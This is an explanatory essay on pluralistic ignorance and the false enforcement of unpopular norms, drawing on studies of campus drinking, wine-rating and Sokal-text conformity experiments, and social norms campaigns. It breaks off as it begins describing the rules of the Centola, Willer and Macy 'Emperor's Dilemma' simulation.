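When asked what share of a group holds a view, someone who has no idea may say 50 percent. People also tend to overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones, which is reasonable when they are unsure. Their estimates will then make popular views look less popular than they are, even if nobody firmly holds a false belief. Miller's definition excludes this kind of uncertainty, but when a survey requires a number, researchers cannot distinguish an uncertain guess from a confident mistake.

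Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries and found that people in every country underestimated how many of their compatriots believed in human-caused climate change. The average error ranged from 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia, which had the smallest share of believers (71 percent), to 20.8 in Brazil, which had the largest (88 percent). The average guesses must have been about 64 percent in Indonesia and 67 percent in Brazil, so the error was larger in Brazil mainly because more people there were believers. A general tendency to guess between 60 and 70 percent would produce this result even if Brazilians were no worse than others at judging their compatriots.

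The question format may have added to the error. Participants had to divide 100 percent among five answers, including "don't know". An even split would have given 40 percent to the two answers that blame human activity and 20 percent to the claim that the climate is not changing, which only 2 percent of Mexicans believe. The measured error also depends on how the answers are grouped. In China, people overestimated the share who thought humans were mainly responsible by 17 points and underestimated the share who thought humans were partly responsible by 29, so they underestimated the combined share by 12 points.

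People can overestimate a small group's share of a population by more than they can underestimate it. *Interplay between social contact and media exposure* (2026), a study of how Americans perceive racial diversity, notes that people also have much more room to overestimate a group that makes up 5 percent of a neighborhood than one that makes up 40 percent. The study therefore recorded only whether each person overestimated, not by how much.

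This objection is weaker against the American carbon tax result. Pulling a true figure of 67 percent toward the middle can bring it down to 50, but not to 37. To guess 37, people must start by assuming that most Americans oppose the tax, which is itself the misperception. Landgren and colleagues likewise found that adding uncertainty and mistaken starting assumptions to their models reduced but did not eliminate the need for lopsided homophily.

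Paying people for accurate guesses discourages careless answers and gives partisans a reason not to use the question to make a political point. But payment can improve only the guesses, not the survey answers used to score them. Researchers cannot check private attitudes, so they reward people for predicting what others reported. A worker who correctly suspects that colleagues lied in the survey will lose money by guessing their real views.

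### Who was asked, and about whom?

The people who answer must also resemble the group they are guessing about. Isenberg and Brauer (2024) studied whether Americans underestimate support for diversity and inclusion. JBHE's *Study Finds Americans Are Underestimating the Country's Overall Support for Diversity* (2025), a news report on their work, gives a gap of 27.6 points in the second experiment and 12.7 points in the third, which used a nationally representative sample. The researchers had also cut the survey from 15 statements to six for the third experiment, so either the change in sample or the shorter survey could explain the smaller gap.

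They also showed that people overestimate support for statements against diversity. According to Isenberg, this rules out the possibility that people simply assume other Americans agree with anything. But people's guesses could still be skewed toward the middle of the scale, which would make them too low for popular statements and too high for unpopular ones.

Geiger and colleagues took their true figures from a separate survey, which was broadly representative but two years older than the guesses. They counted a difference of 5 points or more between guess and true figure as meaningful. Some earlier research had treated any guess within 10 points as accurate, and by that standard Indonesians guessed accurately about one another.

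*Pluralistic Ignorance Research In Psychology* (Sargent and Newman, 2021) reviewed a literature that had gained more than 60 empirical articles in about 20 years, and found that researchers measured pluralistic ignorance in considerably different ways. *Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022) gathered 81 papers, mostly from economics, with 434 measured perceptions and more than a million observations. It included any study that recorded beliefs about other people, whether or not the researchers were looking for mistakes, which reduces the risk of collecting only the striking cases.

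Bursztyn and Yang counted a guess as correct if it fell within half a standard deviation of the truth. More than half the respondents passed on only 20 percent of the topics, but the test is strict. If the standard deviation is that of the guesses, and the guesses form a bell curve centered exactly on the truth, only 38 percent of people will pass. A better sign of real error is that over three-quarters of respondents failed on more than 30 percent of the topics. On a bell curve, that failure rate requires the average guess to be about one standard deviation from the truth. The strongest evidence is that wrong guesses fell disproportionately on one side of the truth, since random carelessness would usually scatter them on both sides. Bursztyn and Yang conclude that measurement error alone does not explain the misperceptions. For opinions, however, the "truth" they compared guesses with is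 still what people reported.

Their most important finding for explaining a group's practice is that people misjudged members of their own group much less than they misjudged outsiders. Respondents asked about "Americans" or "the average student" may picture strangers or the most visible students, but the people who could make life unpleasant for someone who breaks a norm are usually friends and colleagues. In the models of Landgren and colleagues, everyone knows exactly what their own contacts think and is wrong only about the country. A supporter of the carbon tax might guess that 37 percent of the nation supports it and still know which relatives would argue about it.

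## Do students privately dislike the drinking they join in?

College students also misjudge one another's views on alcohol. In 1986 the sociologist H. Wesley Perkins and the psychologist Alan Berkowitz published results from a 1979 survey of the entire student body at a liberal arts college. Students picked one of five statements to describe their own attitude to drinking and one to describe the general attitude on campus. In *College Student Misperceptions of Alcohol and Other Drug Norms Among Peers*, Perkins sorts the five statements into three groups.

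| Attitude to drinking | Students' own attitude | Attitude they attributed to the campus |
|---|---|---|
| Never good, or acceptable without getting drunk | 14% | Almost none |
| Getting drunk occasionally is acceptable if it does not interfere with responsibilities | 66% | About a third |
| Getting drunk occasionally or frequently is acceptable even if it does interfere | 19% | 63% |

Later surveys at the same college found errors of similar size. In one of them, 90 percent of students responded, so an unrepresentative sample is unlikely to explain the error.

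These students did not secretly dislike alcohol, since about 85 percent of them accepted getting drunk at least occasionally. Most of them did reject drinking that interferes with work and other responsibilities, and they wrongly thought the rest of the campus accepted it.

The question about the campus was also vague. A student might answer it by describing the atmosphere at parties, which can be permissive even if most people there hold moderate views. That answer could be true without the student misjudging anyone's views. Princeton University's *On the Campus* (1996) reports a survey in which 97 percent of Princeton respondents said the social atmosphere promoted alcohol use, compared with an average of 65 percent at four-year private institutions.

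### Four studies at Princeton

In four studies of Princeton students, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked about people rather than atmosphere. They reported the results in *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993), and Wardwell describes the methods in *The Effects of the Outdoor Action Frosh Trip on Freshmen's Adaptation* (1999). Most older students at Princeton belonged to eating clubs, which were the center of social life and served free alcohol from Thursday to Saturday night.

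In the first study, students from all four years rated how comfortable they felt with the drinking habits of Princeton students and how comfortable they thought the average student felt. They rated themselves as much less comfortable than the average student. They also overestimated how alike other students' views were, which is a version of Allport's illusion of universality.

In the first study, everyone answered the two questions in the same order, and "the average student" is an abstract figure. Prentice and Miller therefore varied the order in the second study and asked about friends instead. Students still rated themselves as less comfortable with drinking than their friends.

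People seem to judge their friends' drinking better than their friends' feelings about it, which are harder to see. *Using social network analysis to examine alcohol use among adults*, a review, describes a 2017 study by Kenney and colleagues of 108 students living on a campus in the northeastern United States. The students accurately judged how much the friends they named drank, but overestimated how much other people in their residence hall drank.

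The third study followed second-year students, who knew the campus norms but had not yet settled into drinking habits. They rated their own comfort with drinking and the average student's in September and December, and reported how much they drank. Over the semester, the men's attitudes moved toward the view they mistakenly attributed to the average student, while the women's attitudes did not change.

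If the mistake caused this drift, a practice can become popular because people wrongly thought it already was. Suppose that in September every man on a campus rates his comfort with drinking at 5 and puts the average at 8. If by December they have all moved to 7 and still put the average at 8, the error has shrunk from 3 points to 1 because they changed what they want, though a survey would seem to show that they had come to understand one another better. They would also be hiding less dislike, so telling them the true average would do less in December than in September.

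But there is only limited evidence that misjudging their peers' views makes men more comfortable with drinking. Prentice and Miller had no comparison group of men who knew what others thought, and a semester of parties might have the same effect whatever men believe about their peers. In 2006 Neighbors and colleagues found no change over a similar period in how much students overestimated their peers' drinking.

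In *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (1998), Schroeder and Prentice found that first-year men at Princeton closed the gap mainly by lowering their estimate of the average student's comfort with drinking. On a scale from 1 to 11, that estimate fell from 7.87 to 7.12, while the men's own comfort hardly moved, from 7.15 to 7.05. Schroeder and Prentice suggest that new students were less sure of their estimates and so found them easier to revise. Alternatively, actual opinion on campus may have shifted after years of warnings about alcohol.

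In their fourth study, Prentice and Miller asked students about a new ban on beer kegs. Students thought they disliked the ban less than the average student did. Those who felt out of step in this way were less willing to collect signatures against the ban or spend time discussing a protest. They also expected to attend fewer reunions and were less likely to say they would donate to the university, which Prentice and Miller took as signs of alienation.

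The link to reunions has a simpler explanation. Wardwell describes Princeton reunions as full of alcohol, so students uneasy about drinking had good reason to skip them even if they felt attached to the university. The alienation could also have come first, since students who already feel like outsiders may assume that others disagree with them.

### What does "uncomfortable" mean?

The four studies asked students about comfort with the drinking, not whether they wanted it to stop. A student can be uncomfortable with a practice without opposing it.

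In the 1998 study, which used nearly the same questions, new students rated their own comfort with student drinking at 6.98 on average and the typical student's at 7.76. Both ratings are above the scale's midpoint of 6, so new students were, on average, comfortable and thought others were slightly more so. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about a third of the students were on the uncomfortable side. These figures do not show that most students privately opposed the drinking norm.

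The question was also about students' drinking habits in general. A student who enjoys two beers at a party may be uneasy about a roommate who needs looking after the next morning. That student might want others to drink less without wanting to change their own drinking.

Someone can also be uneasy about part of a practice without disliking all of it. Wardwell describes the keg ban as unpopular, even though students on that campus had said they were uneasy about drinking. They may have disliked the excess but enjoyed the parties, or disliked the drinking but resented the university's interference.

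We would have learned more by also asking students how much they would drink if nobody noticed or cared, and whether they would prefer a campus where everyone drank half as much. The first question would measure a student's private preference about their own drinking. The answers could differ, because someone might drink less if left alone but still like being among people who drink.

### An hour in the first week

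Schroeder and Prentice tested whether students would drink less if they learned that their peers also had misgivings about drinking. In the first week of classes, 452 first-year students at Princeton attended one-hour sessions with people from their residential groups. They watched a seven-minute video of students drinking, then had a 20-minute discussion led by an older student.

Of the 452 students, 235 attended peer-oriented sessions, where the leader described the gap between students' own comfort with drinking and the comfort they attributed to others. The group discussed how students could misjudge others in this way and how it might affect social life. The other 217 students attended individual-oriented sessions on making responsible decisions about alcohol, a common form of alcohol education.

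Four to six months later, students from the peer-oriented sessions reported an average of 3.10 drinks a week, compared with 5.05 for the other group. About a fifth of each group did not drink, so the difference came from how much the drinkers drank.

This is a big difference for a 20-minute conversation, but the evidence for it is weak. Only 143 of the 452 students completed the follow-up, 66 from the peer-oriented sessions and 77 from the others. Schroeder and Prentice had to stop collecting answers when the student newspaper ran an article about the project. The students who answered resembled those who did not in gender, ethnicity, varsity sport, comfort with alcohol and fear of other people's disapproval. But the researchers had not recorded how much students drank at the start, because the first week on campus is not a useful baseline.

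The difference was only just statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.05. The analysis also treated the students as independent although they had talked in groups, and ignoring such grouping usually makes a result look more certain than it is. Students who have heard that their peers dislike heavy drinking may also report less of it without drinking less. This is less likely here because none of them said they had connected the follow-up survey with the discussions.

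The study also had no group without a discussion, because university officials did not want to offer a potentially helpful session to only some students. Without one, the study can't show whether the peer-oriented sessions reduced drinking or the individual-oriented ones increased it. A 1992 survey of the same campus gives a rough comparison, though it covered students in all four years.

| Average drinks per week | Peer-oriented sessions | 1992 campus survey | Individual-oriented sessions |
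|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2.29 | 3.0 | 4.02 |
| Men | 3.81 | 5.4 | 5.81 |

For men, most of the difference comes from the peer-oriented group drinking less than the campus average. For women, more than half comes from the individual-oriented group drinking more.

Students in both groups came to think their peers were less comfortable with drinking. Across the whole sample, estimates of the average student's comfort fell from 7.76 to 7.31, with no significant difference between the two groups. This change therefore cannot explain why the peer-oriented students drank less than the other group.

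Schroeder and Prentice concluded that the norm had weakened. After the discussions, all the students had filled in a questionnaire about how much they feared other people's disapproval. In the individual-oriented group, the less comfortable with drinking students with little of this fear felt compared with their peers, the less they drank. Fearful students in that group drank more than average whether or not they felt this difference. In the peer-oriented group, fearful students, like the others, drank less when they felt less comfortable than their peers.

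One possible reason is that the discussion taught students how much their peers' views varied. An average comfort of 7 could mean that everyone is at 7, or that half the students are at 3 and half at 11. A student at 3 would be alone in the first case but have plenty of company in the second. Schroeder and Prentice did not measure beliefs about this variation, and the statistical pattern behind their account was only just significant, so the explanation is a guess. They also suggest that timing mattered, because students who learned of the mistake in the first week could discount their classmates' apparent ease from the start, while the others worked it out gradually after weeks of pressure.

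### From discussions to posters

A college can reach more students with posters and advertisements than with discussions. Social norms marketing uses such media to publicize how moderately most students drink. *Social Norms and the Prevention of Alcohol Misuse in Collegiate Contexts* (2002), a review by Perkins, reported that correcting misperceptions had a substantial positive effect in several pilot studies and campus experiments.

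The next year, Henry Wechsler and colleagues compared American colleges that had run campaigns with colleges that had not, and found no drop in drinking at the colleges with campaigns. A weakness of this comparison is that colleges with worse drinking problems may be more likely to start a campaign.

William DeJong and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly choosing which colleges would run a campaign. In their 2006 trial of 18 colleges, students at the campaign colleges drank less, relative to students at the others, and thought their peers drank less. A second trial at 14 colleges, published in 2009, found neither effect. DeJong's team suggested that campaigns may work less well where many bars and shops near the campus sell alcohol.

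*Social norms information for alcohol misuse in university and college students* (Foxcroft, Moreira and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 70 trials with 44,958 students for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of health research. The trials covered campaigns and personal feedback, which compares a student's own drinking with that of other students. After four months or more, the programs had reduced drinking from about 13.7 to 12.8 drinks a week, and the share of binge drinkers from 43.9 to 41.2 percent. Foxcroft and colleagues judged these effects too small to matter for policy and warned that flaws in the trials could have exaggerated them.

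The reduction in weekly drinking was 0.08 standard deviations, compared with about 0.34 in the Princeton experiment. Striking effects found in small studies often shrink when others repeat the work, and this may be one of them. But few of the trials resembled Schroeder and Prentice's experiment. The closest were those that gave students face-to-face feedback in groups. Five of these, with only 449 students in total, measured how often students drank. The combined estimate was a fall of 0.40 drinking days a week, from 2.74, larger than the 0.32 for individual face-to-face feedback. The margin of error included zero, so Foxcroft and colleagues reported finding no effect. With so few students, a real benefit of that size could easily have gone undetected.

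The review also had little evidence on campaigns. An earlier version, published in 2015, included only three studies of them, according to *New Meta-Analysis of Social Norms Interventions* (2015), a post on a website about the social norms approach.

Another objection is that the review combined programs that did different things. *A Critical Appraisal of the Social Norms Approach as an Interventional Strategy* notes that several also gave students information such as official drinking guidelines or the link between alcohol and depression. The results are hard to interpret because this extra material could have caused an effect or distracted from the message about other students.

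Reviews of online programs are more favorable but not much more reliable. *Digital interventions to moderate alcohol consumption in young people*, an overview of such reviews, found seven that covered only students. All three reviews of internet programs reached some positive conclusions, but none of the seven had a low risk of bias.

### Does the mistake cause the drinking?

Students who think their peers drink heavily tend to drink more themselves. Schroeder and Prentice call this one of the most consistent findings in research on adolescent drinking, but add that few of the studies tested which causes which. Heavy drinkers may spend time with other heavy drinkers, or assume that their own habits are normal. Perkins accepts that people's drinking also affects what they believe about their peers.

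The mistake is widespread. Perkins, Haines and Rice studied colleges across the United States in *Misperceiving the College Drinking Norm and Related Problems* (2005). *Young people's overestimation of peer substance use* reports that 71 percent of their respondents overestimated how much their peers drank. In Hobart and William Smith Colleges' *Students overestimate alcohol abuse*, Haines said that students base their assumptions on the few most visible drinkers. But even if most students hold a false belief, it may not have much effect on what they do.

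The campaigns give a better test, but only if they change what students believe. If a campaign leaves the misperception in place, as in DeJong's second trial, we learn little from its failure about whether the misperception causes drinking.

*An exploratory cluster randomised trial of a university halls of residence* had the same difficulty in Britain. Students in halls with a campaign rated their peers' approval of drinking slightly lower than students in other halls did, with an average score of 9.8 compared with 10.5. But 393 students said they had seen the campaign materials, and only 261 of those surveyed lived in the campaign halls, so at least 132 of the 293 students in the comparison halls must have reported seeing them too. Because of this, the trial could not show much about what happens when students learn the truth about their peers.

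A recent Belgian study is more informative because students' beliefs about each other's drinking did diverge. *Process and outcome evaluation of a social norms approach intervention* compared the University of Antwerp, which ran a campaign, with Ghent University, which did not. In 2021, the median student at both universities guessed that an ordinary student drank 8 glasses a week. By 2023, the median guess had risen to 10 in Ghent but stayed at 8 in Antwerp. The campaign had no significant effect on students' drinking. If each glass of overestimation led students to drink even half a glass more, drinking in Antwerp should have ended up about a glass a week lower relative to Ghent. This is evidence against a strong effect of beliefs on drinking, but with only one university on each side, something else could have raised the guesses in Ghent or hidden a change in drinking.

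When personal feedback works, it is harder to tell why. *Cognitive-Affective Change Mechanisms in Personalized Normative Feedback* explains that the feedback tells heavy drinkers both that others drink less than they thought and that they drink more than others. The second message could make someone cut down even if they had never misjudged how much others drink.

Such feedback also corrects beliefs about what other students do, whereas Prentice and Miller found that Princeton students were wrong about how others felt. A student who learns that classmates have five drinks a week rather than ten still does not know whether they would mind if he had none. The peer-oriented discussions addressed that more directly by asking students whether people who shared their views would support them if they refused to join a drinking game.

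Like a published poll, those discussions may also have helped students change their behavior together, since they heard the news alongside people they were likely to meet at parties. A poster is less effective at this because a student who reads it cannot tell who else has read or believed it. So even if the Princeton result is real, misperception may not have been the only reason students kept drinking.

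Drinking also has social rewards that do not depend on misjudging what other students think. Schroeder and Prentice cite a 1994 study in which students who binged about as often as was normal on their campus had closer relationships with their peers than those who binged more or less often. At Princeton, a student who avoided the eating clubs on a Saturday night missed the main social event of the week, even if they knew what the people there were thinking. Ratings of comfort cannot show whether most of those people liked the party as it was or were stuck in a coordination failure, in which they would have preferred a quieter evening together.

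## Why would people enforce a norm they dislike?

Fear of disapproval can explain why a student drinks at a party he would rather have skipped, but not why he would then make fun of a friend who asks for water. Mocking the friend may end the friendship, and it makes it harder for him to ask for water himself next week. Likewise, an office worker who hates working late may have a reason to stay until eight, but has no obvious reason to complain about a colleague who left at six.

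Most theories of norms assume that people enforce a norm because they gain when others obey it. The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn called this a regulatory interest. Someone who fishes in a shared lake, for example, has a regulatory interest in a catch limit because more fish will be left if the neighbors respect it. But the student at the party would be better off if everyone ignored the norm.

His teasing matters because enforcement makes a practice harder to end. In Andersen's tale, the pretense collapses once a child laughs at the naked emperor and nothing bad happens. If the people nearby had scolded the child, everyone else would have had a good reason to keep quiet, even those who suspected that the whole crowd could see the emperor was naked.

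### Proving that you mean it

People may enforce a norm they dislike because they would be punished for not enforcing it. In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod used the term "metanorm" for a norm that requires people to enforce another norm. For example, some schools have an honor code that makes it an offense not to report cheating. A student who dislikes the code may still report a classmate to avoid being punished. This explanation is incomplete because it doesn't explain why people enforce the metanorm.

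Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) argued in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* that people who comply with a norm under pressure also enforce it to look sincere. This explanation doesn't require a metanorm. True believers, who privately support the norm, are not satisfied with compliance alone, because someone who complies only to win approval may stop when nobody is watching. The University of California, for example, had its employees swear that they took their oath of allegiance freely and "without any mental reservation". Complying doesn't prove that a doubter is sincere, so the doubter may also criticize people who break the norm, as believers do. Willer and colleagues called this false enforcement, which means publicly enforcing a norm without privately supporting it.

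People who privately doubt a norm may feel a strong need to prove their sincerity if they think others can see through their pretense, as the confused student in the lecture does. The student at the party may tease his friend to hide his own reluctance.

This explanation is hard to test on real events. In 1978 more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died in Guyana after he told them to drink poison. One member, Christine Miller, had argued against it in front of the congregation, and others shouted her down. Some of them may have been hiding their own doubts, but Willer and colleagues acknowledge that we will never know. The researchers therefore used experiments in which they could estimate what people privately thought.

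### Two identical wines

They modeled their first experiment on Solomon Asch's 1951 study of conformity. Asch asked people which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. People who answered alone almost never made a mistake. But when Asch had everyone before them give the same wrong answer, participants answered wrongly 32 percent of the time, and 74 percent of them did so at least once.

Asch's participants could only agree or disagree with the group, but Willer and colleagues also let theirs punish someone who disagreed. They had 52 students taste three nonalcoholic wines. Wines A and B came from the same bottle, and wine C contained vinegar. Each student sat at a computer and saw made-up ratings attributed to five other people in the room. Four of these ratings appeared before the student's turn. They were high for A and far lower for B, on average even lower than for C. After the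 student had rated the wines, the fifth rater dissented and gave A and B the same high grade.

To make the students anxious about seeming unsophisticated, the researchers told them that the group would meet for a discussion afterwards, and that three of the first four raters had taken a popular wine class but the dissenter had not.

Of the 51 students with usable data (a computer crash destroyed one student's), 27 rated B below the identical wine A, 13 rated the two equally, and 11 rated B higher. Each student then graded the other five in the group on their ability to judge wine. Half the students believed these grades would be anonymous. The rest believed that the whole group would see them, and that they had to give theirs first. Students learned whether their grades would be anonymous only after rating the wines, so this could not have affected whether they agreed with the group.

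Students who had gone along with the group and rated B below A gave the four conformers better grades than the dissenter when the grades were public, but favored the dissenter when the grades were anonymous. Students who had not gone along with the group favored the dissenter in both cases.

Some of the 27 may have honestly preferred wine A. People who taste two identical wines should prefer each about equally often, and 11 students preferred B even though the group had condemned it. At least as many might have preferred A without any pressure, so the group persuaded or intimidated no more than about 16. But even a student who found A slightly better was closer to the dissenter than to the four, who had put B two or three letter grades below A. Such a student would understandably favor the dissenter anonymously, but the switch in public is harder to explain without the audience.

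### Praise for a meaningless text

The second experiment used an extract from a hoax article that the physicist Alan Sokal had deliberately made unintelligible. Willer and colleagues attributed the extract to an invented Harvard philosopher and asked 76 students to grade it. The 16 who graded it privately gave it an average of 1.56 on a scale where an A is 4, which is between a C and a D. The other 60 first saw four simulated students give it As and Bs, and then gave it an average of 2.73, close to a B. A simulated dissenter then gave it Cs and Ds, and the students graded one another as before.

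Students who had praised the text gave the other admirers higher grades than the dissenter in public, but graded them about the same anonymously. The wine experiment gave stronger evidence of hidden disagreement, because conformers there preferred the dissenter when they graded anonymously. Some students may have been unsure whether the text was deep or just badly written.

Being observed also affected the students who had given the text a poor grade. They favored the dissenter in both conditions, but more strongly in public. They had not given in to the group, so they had no false praise to cover up. Perhaps people in public back up whatever they have already said. A student who has just praised a text would look foolish giving top marks to someone who called it bad. If so, conformers who criticize a dissenter may want to look consistent rather than sincere, though either motive would lead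 them to give the dissenter a poor grade.

### How far do the experiments reach?

In a pilot of the wine experiment with 18 students, the simulated raters praised wine C, which contained vinegar, and gave wine B very low marks. The students still rated B well above C, by 3.83 to 2.78 on a scale where a grade of A counts as 5. Because they did not conform, they had no pretense to defend. Willer and colleagues suggest that when social pressure is weak, false enforcement may require people to be somewhat unsure of their own judgment.

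A worker who knows she hates the late evenings may still be unsure whether a good colleague ought to stay, and that doubt might be enough to make her yield to the group. People sometimes yield even when they are certain. Asch's participants could see which line was right and still gave the wrong answer about a third of the time, though they faced a real group rather than a computer screen.

The experiments also made enforcement unusually easy. The researchers asked for the grades, so the students did not have to interrupt anyone or start an argument. Giving a stranger a bad grade did not harm the student and barely hurt the stranger. Willer and colleagues note that false enforcement would probably be less common if enforcers had something to lose. But they expect it to be stronger in religious, military or professional groups, whose members depend on one another's approval.

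The samples were also small. If the 27 students who preferred wine A were split evenly, the wine experiment's main comparison had 13 or 14 people in each condition. The text experiment found a similar pattern with different students, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Private belief is the hardest part to establish. The researchers inferred what the conformers thought from the anonymous grades and from the ratings of people who had judged the wines or the text without a group. They did not ask the conformers directly, because people tend to give answers that match what they have already said. Social pressure may affect even anonymous grades. Jordan and Rand (2019), in *Signaling when no one is watching*, argue that people often punish out of habits suited to protecting a reputation, even when no one can see them. If such habits influenced the anonymous grades, the experiments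 understate how far the students' public grades departed from their private views.

### Do enforcers look sincere?

False enforcement hides a person's real opinion only if observers think it is sincere. In their third study, Willer and colleagues told 45 students about an invented discussion of the Sokal text, in which two people praised the text and a third sharply criticized it. In one version, the first person to praise it then rated the other supporter's competence at 8 out of 10 and the critic's at 3. In the other version, he gave both a 5. Students who read that he had rated the critic lower put his private liking for the text at 7.73 out of 10, compared with 6.31 among the other students, and were less likely to suspect him of pretending.

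This inference is often reasonable, because most enforced norms probably have real support. It goes wrong when observers misjudge how much. Suppose 100 people comply with a norm that only 20 of them believe in, though everyone assumes that 80 do. Believers have a 60 percent chance of scolding someone who breaks the norm, and doubters a 30 percent chance.

| | Believers who scold | Doubters who scold | Chance that a scolder is a believer | Chance that a silent person is a believer |
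|---|---|---|---|---|
| What observers assume | 48 | 6 | 89% | 70% |
| What is true | 12 | 24 | 33% | 13% |

Observers are right that scolders are more likely than silent people to be believers. But two-thirds of the scolders are doubters, and a doubter who scolds appears 89 percent likely to be a believer, up from 70 percent before scolding. Anyone who judged the norm's popularity by how many people enforce it would also be badly misled.

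Someone who enforces a norm they dislike can mislead others about the norm as well as about their own views. In an experiment described in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019), participants who read about someone dropping crumpled paper on the ground became less confident that there was a norm against littering. They became more confident again when a bystander asked the person to pick it up. A person who privately doubts a norm but scolds a friend for breaking it therefore gives onlookers more evidence for the norm, and some of them may then enforce it themselves.

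Enforcing the norm stops working as a disguise if doubters do it more often than believers. In the example, suppose that doubters now scold 80 percent of the time and believers 40 percent, and that observers know this. They would think a scolder had a 67 percent chance of being a believer, compared with 92 percent for someone who kept quiet. Willer and colleagues thought this might happen in groups where anxious new recruits do most of the enforcing and true believers leave it to them.

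### When enforcement looks suspicious

Kim and Zuckerman Sivan pointed out in *Faking It Is Hard to Do* (2017) that people often suspect enforcers. According to a Korean saying, the dog that scolds another dog for being dirty is the dirtier one. During China's Cultural Revolution, people who accused others of disloyalty to Mao often came under suspicion themselves.

How observers explain someone's criticism of a violator depends on whether anyone asked for the critic's opinion. If everyone at a meeting is asked what they think of the violator, refusing to criticize looks like approval, so a critic seems to have an ordinary reason to speak. If nobody asked, the critic could have kept quiet without appearing to approve, and observers may wonder why he spoke. They are especially likely to suspect a hidden motive when members fear being exposed as secret violators.

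Voluntary enforcement can be the best proof of sincerity, but only when people are free not to enforce the norm. Someone asked for an opinion at a meeting can still defend the violator, so the answer is some evidence of what that person believes. A student who reports a cheat because an honor code requires it may only want to stay out of trouble.

To test their explanation, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan had 509 Americans read a story about six new college students discussing whether to ban alcohol on campus. Five students publicly opposed a ban. An administrator then accidentally revealed that the sixth privately supported one. The administrator announced that another student had also supported a ban in a private questionnaire, and the exposed student hinted that he knew who it was. After reading one of four endings, participants rated how likely it was that a particular public opponent of the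 ban was the other secret supporter. Another 574 people read a version in which the students had never met before and the exposed student gave no hint.

| What the student did | Suspicion when exposure was a threat (1 to 10) | Suspicion without that threat (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for an opinion, condemned the exposed student's view | 4.62 | 4.23 |
| Asked for an opinion, called all views equally valid | 6.74 | 6.32 |
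| Condemned the exposed student's view without being asked | 6.02 | 4.49 |
| Said nothing, and nobody asked | 4.77 | 5.47 |

Students who condemned the view when asked looked more sincere than those who declined to, consistent with the third study by Willer and colleagues. Condemning it unasked raised suspicion if the student had reason to fear exposure. Without that threat, students who condemned it unasked looked more sincere than those who stayed silent, provided they gave a reason for their criticism.

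Some of the suspicion may have come from the interruption itself. In a further test, a student under threat of exposure interrupted to say how much he was enjoying the discussion. Readers suspected him even more than they suspected a student who interrupted to condemn. Readers also knew that one of the five was hiding something, which people at a party usually don't know, so they were looking for a culprit.

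The students in the wine and text experiments had been asked to give grades, which made public criticism a fairly safe way to look sincere. The experiments therefore don't show that doubters will criticize someone unprompted. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan suggest that groups may often enforce their norms too little because people fear that enforcing them will look suspicious. But they did not test whether potential enforcers foresee this reaction, and they acknowledge that purges produce a great deal of enforcement despite the suspicion. One reason may be that silence is dangerous when a crowd expects everyone to denounce the accused. Someone who says nothing is then in much the same position as the student who declined to condemn, whom readers suspected most.

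### Evidence from larger studies and real cases

Newer experiments have tested the effect of an audience with far larger samples. In *Punitive but Discerning*, Jordan and Kteily (2025) ran eight studies with 15,472 Americans on how people respond to alleged wrongdoing in politically charged cases. Participants were more likely to punish when a member of their own party could see them do it, even if they doubted that the punishment was right.

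Punishing cost money in some of these studies. Democrats could donate 30 cents to a group that wanted to hold a biologist accountable for alleged harassment. The supplement to *Punitive but discerning* reports one comparison in which, among people who had understood the instructions, 32 percent donated when another participant would know and 24 percent when nobody would. That other participant would decide how much of a dollar to share with them, so they might have been trying to make money. But when the case against the biologist was ambiguous, people in a pilot expected a donation to earn them, on average, only about 10 extra cents from an ordinary Democrat and 24 cents from a strong supporter of the #MeToo movement against sexual harassment. Both amounts are less than the 30 cents a donation cost.

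Being watched did not consistently make people think the punishment was more justified, so most had probably not changed their minds. They were not all deliberately trying to look good either, since the effect of an audience shrank but usually remained after the researchers controlled for how much people said they wanted to look good.

These studies support part of the argument for false enforcement, since people punished more in public without becoming more convinced that they should. But the norms were different, because a Democrat who doubts an accusation against one biologist may still sincerely oppose harassment, while the student at the party wants the drinking norm itself to disappear.

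Observers do not always admire zeal. In *How Reputation Does (and Does Not) Drive People to Punish Without Looking*, Jordan and Kteily (2023) found that people preferred punishers who had first considered an opposing view. Participants also looked at opposing views more often when others could see whether they had. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* gives less support to the idea that people punish to win approval. It found that people who punished on someone else's behalf did not use punishment to compete for partners.

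Some real cases fit the distinction between enforcers who are asked to judge and those who volunteer. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan cite research on French magistrates who gained status in the 1990s by investigating corrupt politicians, which was part of their job. Among American stand-up comedians, Joe Rogan was criticized as a self-promoter after he publicly accused another comedian of stealing jokes. Marc Maron, who asked the same comedian about the accusation in an interview on his podcast, largely escaped such criticism. These cases show how others judged the enforcers, but not whether the enforcers privately believed in the norm. To find false enforcement outside the laboratory, researchers would need to know both what people privately thought and whom they punished.

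Unprompted enforcement also seems to be uncommon among strangers, who made up the groups in the wine and text experiments. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) asked people to predict how someone would respond to a range of norm violations. When the violator was a stranger, 60 percent of the predicted responses were to do nothing and 8 percent were to confront the person, compared with 22 and 35 percent when the violator was someone close. The study did not observe actual behavior, and most of the violations were ones people really did disapprove of. If the same pattern holds for unpopular norms, the student who asks for water is more likely to be confronted by his friends than by the rest of the party. His friends are also the most likely to know whether the person teasing him really likes to drink.

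## How can a few believers lead a whole population to enforce a norm?

When a student teases a friend for asking for water and others join in, the pressure may spread to people who have never met anyone who likes the norm. In *The Emperor's Dilemma*, Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) built a computer model of this process to see how few true believers could start a cascade of false enforcement.

In a simulation, unlike in a real group, the researcher decides who believes what, but the results are only as reliable as the simulation's rules.

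### The rules

The model has 1,000 agents, or simulated people, each on its own cell of a 40 by 25 grid. The grid wraps around at the edges, so every agent has eight neighbors, including diagonal ones. Six quantities describe the agents.

| Symbol | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| *B* | Private belief | +1 for a true believer, −1 for a doubter |
| *C* | Compliance | +1 for complying, −1 for defying the norm |
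| *E* | Enforcement | +1 for pressing neighbors to comply, −1 for pressing them to defy, 0 for neither |
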